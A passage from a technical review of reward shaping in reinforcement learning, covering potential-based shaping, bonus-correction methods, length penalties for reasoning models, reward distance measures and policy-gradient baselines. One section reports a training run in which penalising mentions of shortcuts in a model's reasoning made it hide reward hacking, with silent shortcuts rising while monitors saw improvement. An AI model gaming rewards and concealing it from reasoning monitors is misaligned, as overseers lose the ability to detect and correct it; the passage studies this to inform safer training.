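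*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that giving each bonus only once avoids such loops but doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Suppose an exit one step away gives a reward of 1, and a detour to pick up a key delays that reward by two steps. With γ = 0.9 and no bonus, the detour is worth 0.81, compared with 1 for exiting directly. A single bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key on the first step raises the detour's value to 1.31, making it the best route even if the key is useless.

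Forbes and colleagues compare several ways to make such bonuses safe. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) pays the agent a bonus Fᵢ at step i and takes it back at a later step t by subtracting

γⁱ⁻ᵗFᵢ.

The subtraction is larger than the bonus because the objective discounts it more heavily. Suppose an episode has three steps, with bonuses of 0.2 on the first and 0.3 on the second. With γ = 0.9, taking both back on the last step requires subtracting 0.2/0.81 + 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.58. Discounted to the first step, this subtraction is 0.47, which equals the discounted sum of the two bonuses.

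Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) preserves the ranking of policies because the bonuses it adds and subtracts sum to zero over every episode. The proof requires the program to subtract each bonus exactly once, and never before adding it. It also assumes that episodes end and that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. An earlier method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), subtracts all the bonuses on the last step. GRM can instead subtract each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes first.

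These methods sped up learning in small grid and cliff-walking tasks. But in Montezuma's Revenge, neither they nor PIES, which gradually fades the advice out, outperformed an agent with unmodified RND bonuses. The penalties in the formula may be one reason. With γ = 0.99, taking back a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a penalty of about 23,000. The penalty also depends on everything the agent did earlier in the episode, so a network whose only input is the current screen cannot predict it.

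A shorter delay makes the penalties smaller, but it also reduces how long the agent keeps its bonus. With a delay of zero, the agent gets no bonus.

ADOPS corrects only those bonuses that would change which action is best. Let V_E and Q_E be the optimal values from the original rewards, and let V_I be the most bonus the agent can collect while following an originally optimal policy. If an action is suboptimal, ADOPS adds

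min(0, V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F − ε)

to its bonus F, where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose the action's original value is 0.3 below the best, V_I(s) is 0.2, and the action offers 0.8 in present and future bonuses. The sum is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.3, so ADOPS reduces the bonus by slightly more than 0.3. If the action offered only 0.4, the sum would be positive and the agent would keep the whole bonus. For an optimal action, a similar formula raises the bonus if the action would otherwise fall behind.

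ADOPS outperformed unmodified RND in Montezuma's Revenge. This is evidence that ADOPS helps learning in one very hard game, but not that it left the optimal policy unchanged, because the implemented version relies on estimated values.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that bonuses without an invariance guarantee can help or hurt, depending on the task. In a small grid with lava, PPO succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time without a bonus and 52.3 per cent with an untuned RND bonus. Results varied by about 20 points between the ten random seeds, so this difference could be due to chance. In a larger grid where the agent had to find a key and open a door, PPO alone succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time. Success rose to 97.6 per cent with bonuses that a language model wrote and then revised after short trial runs. For an agent that almost never reaches the goal, a distorted objective may do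 less harm than having no guidance.

### Length penalties on reasoning

Models trained to reason often produce very long answers, so designers subtract a length penalty from the reward. This differs from the division by length in GRPO's loss, which changes the update but not the reward.

Nohara and colleagues compare several versions. In RLOO-LP, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer earns

1 − α × S((length − mean)/standard deviation),

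where S is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and the mean and standard deviation are those of right answers to the same prompt. In ALP, an answer earns

(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − β × length × max(accuracy on this prompt, 1/G),

where G is the group size. ALP therefore penalises length more heavily on prompts that the model usually gets right.

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token. Suppose a model could solve 90 per cent of problems with 10,000 tokens each, or 80 per cent with 2,000. With a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the long style scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and the short style scores 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76, so the best policy is now the less accurate one.

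RLOO-LP limits this loss because the penalty applies only to right answers and, for a given mean and standard deviation, their reward is always between 1 − α and 1. The best model under the new reward is therefore at least 1 − α times as accurate as the most accurate one available, as with the "thinking reward" for reasoning traces.

However, RLOO-LP keeps favouring shorter answers no matter how short they become. Each update favours the shorter answers in the current batch, even though halving the length of every answer would also halve the mean and standard deviation of the lengths and leave all rewards unchanged.

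GRPO's normalisation can cause a different problem with ALP. If all eight answers in a group are right, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the penalty's weight β, so in these groups a small penalty has the same effect as a large one. Dr. GRPO avoids this by not dividing by the standard deviation.

A potential-based penalty could not replace these formulas, because it would cancel within the group.

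Length penalties change the objective, but they can still improve accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained models with penalties of different strengths, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer and the same number of training steps for every run of a given model and task. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 per cent with the best ALP setting, using about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5 per cent and over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

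These two numbers are from the case where the effect was largest, and they come from comparing the best of several penalty strengths with a single baseline. On Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty did as well as the best ALP setting or slightly better. But in many combinations of model and test, including some programming tests, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell.

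To find out why, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. The most common answer kept getting more accurate as reasoning got longer, even where individual answers got less accurate. Longer reasoning also scattered the individual answers more widely around the most common one. A length penalty may therefore help people who take a single answer but hurt those who sample many and take the most common one.

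### A penalty on the wrong text

A penalty can also fail because the program applies it to the wrong part of the output. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning.

Suppose an honest attempt scores 0.6 on average, a shortcut scores 0.9, and the penalty is 0.5.

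| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty for taking the shortcut | Penalty for mentioning the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Penalizing the shortcut itself makes honesty the optimal policy, whereas the misplaced penalty makes it optimal to stay silent and doesn't reduce the reward for taking the shortcut.

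Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, the frequency of words related to shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

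If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10 per cent. The drop of 61 per cent would then mostly reflect a change in what the model wrote. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while shortcuts became more common.

Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning removed from the penalty's input. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training, which supports the explanation that the misplaced penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

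## Same optimal policy, different learned policy

Suppose an agent chooses among three options, A, B and C, which earn 1, 0.9 and 0. The designer changes these rewards to 1, 0 and 0.9. A is still the best option, so the optimal policy stays the same. But a learner that never finds A now settles on C, the worst option under the original rewards, instead of B.

Even a learner that finds A can end up with a bad policy if training stops early. Suppose it initially chooses A with probability 0.001 and B and C with equal probability. Each update multiplies the probability of each option by exp(0.1 × its reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is a natural policy gradient update without sampling noise. The table shows the average original reward the learner earns.

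| Updates | Trained on 1, 0.9, 0 | Trained on 1, 0, 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 600 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The training curves would not show the difference, because both learners always have the same score on the reward they are training on. After 100 updates, that score is 0.90.

Poor exploration and restricted policies cause the same problem. If the learner has to sample its options, nine out of ten batches of 100 attempts at the starting probabilities will contain no A. If its policy can't choose A more than 10 per cent of the time, the best policy it can learn from the original rewards is worth 0.91, but the changed rewards lead it to one worth 0.10.

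This is why Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the order of all policies, including those that choose at random, and not only the ranking of the options. Lowering B's reward from 0.9 to 0.4 keeps A above B and B above C, but a coin toss between A and C, worth 0.5, is now better than B.

### Measuring the loss from a changed reward

Few learned or hand-written rewards preserve the policy order exactly, so researchers have tried to measure how far a changed reward departs from the original. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC. It first removes any potential shaping by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

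R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are random states and actions. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving s, for example, it lowers R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1.

For a single choice, the distance between the rewards 1, 0.9, 0 and 1, 0, 0.9 is 0.82. Lowering B's reward in the first set from 0.9 to 0.4 gives a distance of 0.27 from the original, and doubling all the rewards gives 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this requires a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different reward functions.

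Gleave and colleagues also prove that an agent that follows the best policy for the changed reward loses at most

16K‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

in original return. Here ‖R‖ is the size of the original reward, and K is large if the transitions used for the comparison poorly cover those that the two optimal policies visit. The loss therefore goes to zero with the distance, but the bound is very loose. In the three-state example from the start of the report, with uniform coverage, K can be as high as 18, so the distance is multiplied by up to 2,880‖R‖.

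The bound also compares only optimal policies. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) consider every pair of policies. To compute the distance between two rewards, they remove potential shaping and average-preserving redistribution, divide each reward by its size, and measure how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. If training moves the agent to a policy that the changed reward scores at least as high as the previous one, the loss in original return is at most a constant times the distance. This loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They also prove a lower bound of the same form on the worst such loss, so a large distance guarantees that some such move is harmful.

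In the three-option example, the worst such move loses 0.99. It goes from a policy that chooses A 90 per cent of the time and B otherwise to one that always chooses C, and the changed rewards score both policies at 0.9. If the designer only lowers B's reward to 0.4, the worst loss is 0.5. Comparing optimal policies would give a loss of zero in both cases.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. One of their measures had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss between optimal policies, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Their distance is harder to estimate in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of it, although the true distance is zero. They estimated 1.71 for the reversed reward, so the shaped version still ranked as closer to the original.

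*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's averaging step evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. But a distance computed only on familiar data can miss differences elsewhere, as a test by Gleave and colleagues shows. They used several rewards to train agents to move around a wall to a goal, then tested the same rewards with the wall moved. One of them, the "mirage" reward, equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

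| Training reward | EPIC distance, expert's data | EPIC distance, mixed data | True return | True return, wall moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (state only) | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

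The mirage reward looks identical to the true one on the expert's data, yet it produces one of the worst agents. The expert never goes near the remote spot, but the mirage reward gives an agent an incentive to go there. Low error on a fixed dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss after training. Adding random movement to the expert's data exposed the problem.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

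A reward with potential-based shaping added has a distance of zero from the original reward, but the shaping can still change what an agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains this by comparing two Q-learning agents that see the same experience. One starts from Q₀ and receives shaping rewards, while the other starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives only the original rewards.

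Suppose that, so far, learning has changed both agents' Q-values by the same amounts, Δ. The shaped agent's next error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a).

The other agent's error is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

These are equal because Φ(s′) does not depend on the next action and can therefore move outside the maximum. Both agents make the same update, and by induction all their later updates are the same too.

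The two agents also behave alike if their choice of action depends only on differences between Q-values, as it does in greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax selection. If they instead choose actions in proportion to their Q-values, they can behave differently. For example, if the shaped agent has Q-values of 2 and 1 in a state with potential 8, the other agent has 10 and 9. The shaped agent then chooses the better action 67 per cent of the time, and the other agent chooses it 53 per cent of the time.

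The proof covers Q-values stored in a table, and Wiewiora left continuous states to later work. In a neural network, changing the starting value of one state usually changes the values of others. Müller and Kudenko add that the equivalence fails for potentials that change during training, even though such potentials can still preserve the optimal policy.

The equivalence shows how a valid potential can decide which policy an agent learns. Suppose the agent starts with Q-values of 0, always takes the option with the highest Q-value, and breaks ties at random. The options again earn 1, 0.9 and 0. The episode ends after one choice, so shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from all three rewards.

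| Potential of the starting state | Shaped rewards for A, B and C | Where the agent settles | Average original reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1, −1.1, −2 | A | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1, 0.9, 0 | A or B, whichever it tries first | 0.95 |
| −2 | 3, 2.9, 2 | The first option it tries | 0.63 |

All three potentials preserve the order of policies, but the agent explores differently under 2 and −2. With a potential of 2, every option returns less than the agent estimated, so it tries them all. With −2, the first option it tries returns more than estimated, and the agent never tries another.

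Hounwanou and colleagues write that a poor potential "can only slow learning". This is too strong for agents that don't keep exploring, since the one here stays with C forever if it tries C first. Even with exploration, learning can be very slow. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when an agent has to reach a goal and its initial Q-values are too low, finding the goal for the first time can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. Optimistic initial values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments.

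### Experiments with valid potentials

Müller and Kudenko's grid experiment shows the same dependence, since even the optimal value function failed as a potential with some initial Q-values. In another experiment on the same kind of grid, they based the potential on the distance to the goal. They tried initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1, and added various constants to the potential of every non-terminal state. For each initial value, only one of the constants they tried let the agent learn the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. For an initial value of 1, that constant was −1, which cancels the initial value.

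With the reward changed to −1 for every step, the recommended constant was about −20. Some runs converged quickly, while others got stuck returning to the place where a time limit had ended an earlier episode. Moving from a potential of about −20 to a final potential of 0 adds almost 20 to the reward, so any ending looked attractive to the agent. Pardo and colleagues' correction for time limits avoids this bonus because the potential keeps its ordinary value at the time limit.

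The constant also mattered for DQN. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, constants that lowered the shaped reward or left it unchanged led to faster learning than no shaping, while constants that raised it left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, where the reward is -1 per step, the agent solved the task reliably only when the constant added 0 or 1 to the reward per step.

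The shape of the potential can also mislead the agent. With γ = 0.95, an agent in a state with potential 0.8 receives a negative shaping reward for any increase in potential smaller than about 0.042, because discounting the next state's potential subtracts more than the increase adds. Shaping then discourages small steps in the right direction, although the theorem still holds.

### Separating the causes

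These experiments show that the learned policy can change, but they don't separate the possible causes. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) isolates some of them by varying the baseline in a policy gradient. A baseline doesn't change the average update, and the paper uses pairs of baselines chosen to produce equally noisy updates.

In one test, Chung and colleagues ran natural policy gradient 15 times per baseline on a problem with three options, which earned 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent started by choosing the best option less than 1 per cent of the time. Baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one that minimises variance give the same variance, but every run with the higher baseline reached the best option, while some runs with the lower one ended at the second-best. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach the best option.

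An update makes the sampled option more likely whenever its reward exceeds the baseline. With a low baseline, the agent therefore becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tries, and each repeat strengthens that tendency. A baseline between the rewards of the best and second-best options avoids this, because every sample then makes the best option more likely. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that less aggressive updates may matter more than lower variance.

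The exact gradient follows the same path under every baseline, so these failures come from learning on samples. With a baseline of −1 and two options worth 1 and 0, the share of runs that got stuck at the worse option rose from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent as the step size increased. Doubling both the rewards and the baseline has the same effect as doubling the step size, so it can make failure more likely even though it doesn't change which option is better.

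Exploration is the other part of the problem. Chung and colleagues prove that the agent converges to the best option with any bounded baseline if a separate behaviour policy keeps trying every option often enough and importance weights correct the updates. The chance of trying each option can shrink, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of updates. The weights can increase the variance of the updates when the policy is still close to random, but they limit it when the policy is nearly certain, which is when agents get stuck.

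The same pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms with goal rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With the lowest baseline, agents converged to policies that reached no goal. The updates used exact Q-values, so errors in value estimation can't explain this.

A potential can have the same effect, because it serves as a baseline in a policy gradient that uses step-by-step credit and no critic. The valid potentials of 2 and −2 in the earlier table correspond to baselines with the same values.

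With function approximation, shaping can also make values harder to learn. It shifts every policy's return equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best among those a network can represent. But the network that estimates values must now fit V − Φ instead of V. Suppose the true values rise steadily along a corridor, while the potential jumps up and down from one position to the next. A small network may fit the true values well and the shaped values badly, and its errors can change which action the agent chooses. A potential close to V makes fitting easier, because V − Φ is then close to zero.

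A task may also have several optimal policies. If two routes to the goal are equally short, shaping leaves both optimal, but a higher potential along one makes the agent likely to try it first and stay with it. The designer may care which one it takes. Gleave and colleagues describe a grid where two rewards have the same optimal policy if the floor is dry, but one of them makes a detour away from a cliff worthwhile if the agent might slip. If the floor became slippery after training, it could matter just as much which of two equally good routes the agent had learned.

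### Aids that fail the test and still help

The changed reward from the start of this section can even be useful. If the learner with exact updates trains on 1, 0, 0.9 for 100 updates and then on the original rewards for another 100, it ends with an average original reward of 0.99. The changed reward makes B unlikely, and the original reward then makes C unlikely, so the learner mostly chooses A. If it trains on the original rewards for all 200 updates, it reaches only 0.90, because it spends most of its time on B, which is almost as good as A.

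In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in language models. They trained Pythia-2.8B to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. They used a separate, high-quality reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave most of them similar scores.

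| Training reward | Pairs of the model's answers ranked correctly | Variance of the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| Learned rewards (five versions) | 59–66% | 0.314–0.630 |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward also worked better than the true reward. Razin and colleagues prove that, with other factors fixed, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound on training time is ten times larger.

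The compressed reward preserves the order of individual answers but not necessarily the order of policies, as the coin toss between A and C showed. The experiment therefore does not test potential-based shaping, but it does show that a more accurate reward is not always more useful for training. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The advantage of the learned rewards was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with them and could fall as the model exploited their errors.

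Müller and Kudenko (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They had a vision-language model judge which of two images from a simulated robot task was closer to the goal. They then trained a scoring model on these judgements and used its scores either as a potential or as an extra reward. The table compares the two uses over five runs per task.

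| Task | Correct judgements | Result with scores as a reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microwave | 75% | Similar to the potential |
| Top burner | 70% | Worse |
| Light switch | 60% | Worse |
| Button | 59% | Worse |
| Window | 55% | Similar to the potential |

The accuracy of the judgements didn't predict when the unproved reward would do harm. That reward worked on the window task, where the judgements were 55 per cent accurate, but failed on the burner task, where they were 70 per cent accurate. On two other tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the judgements were no better than chance. The potential helped only slightly on those tasks, and a hand-written reward with no invariance guarantee did clearly better. On the button task, however, the hand-written reward did worse than the potential.

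Another test shows that a gain from shaping doesn't prove that the potential is informative. Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave the wrong answer every time. Agents trained with this potential started slowly on the door task but eventually did better than agents with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping rewards improved exploration even though they pointed away from the goal.

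Earlier sections describe other methods that help without passing the test. Ordinary PPO often beats the version with the correct discount weights, relabelled data can help even though its mix of goals is biased, and GRPO works in practice even though dividing by σ reweights the prompts.

### Should designers require a proof?

Hounwanou and colleagues argue that any system that uses a language model's feedback for reinforcement learning should adopt potential-based shaping or "explicitly justify deviations". They checked their three-state example with potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the original rewards, and the optimal policy didn't change. A designer can therefore use a language model's scores as potentials even if the scores might be inaccurate.

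The best argument for this position is that a test covers only the conditions under which it is run. An agent trained on the rewards 1, 0 and 0.9 chooses A and passes. If A later becomes unavailable, an agent that maximizes this reward will choose C. Gleave and colleagues describe this failure with the same three-way ranking. A proof that holds for all environments rules out this failure. The argument is strongest for agents that continue to learn or plan with the reward after the environment changes. A fixed policy that has only learned to choose A might fail whichever reward it was trained on.

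Measured performance can also be misleading about the reward itself. In the experiment with the wall, the policies trained alongside the two rewards learned from demonstrations scored −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Conversely, a sound reward can look bad because the algorithm failed to optimise it. If a proof shows that the aid didn't change the optimum, the designer can look for the fault in the learning process.

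Those who judge changes by performance can reply that designers deploy a learned policy, not the optimal one. Leaving the training signal unchanged is the safest choice by the standard of invariance, but in Müller and Kudenko's robot experiments, many runs with the plain reward earned nothing throughout training. A change that distorts the objective but produces a working robot is more useful. Bahrpeyma also notes that classical shaping still evaluates policies on the original objective, so measuring performance on it hardly departs from the theory.

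This reply depends on being able to measure the original objective. That is easy in a simulator, but Razin and colleagues had to use another reward model in place of human judgements, which are expensive. A measurement also applies only to a particular amount of training, so someone who compared Razin and colleagues' rewards after one epoch could choose a learned reward that later makes the model worse.

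If a finished policy will run in conditions like those it was tested in, good performance on the original objective is stronger evidence than a proof about the optimum. Test results aren't enough for a reward that other people will reuse, train on for longer or apply in new environments, because its designer can't test every policy it will produce.
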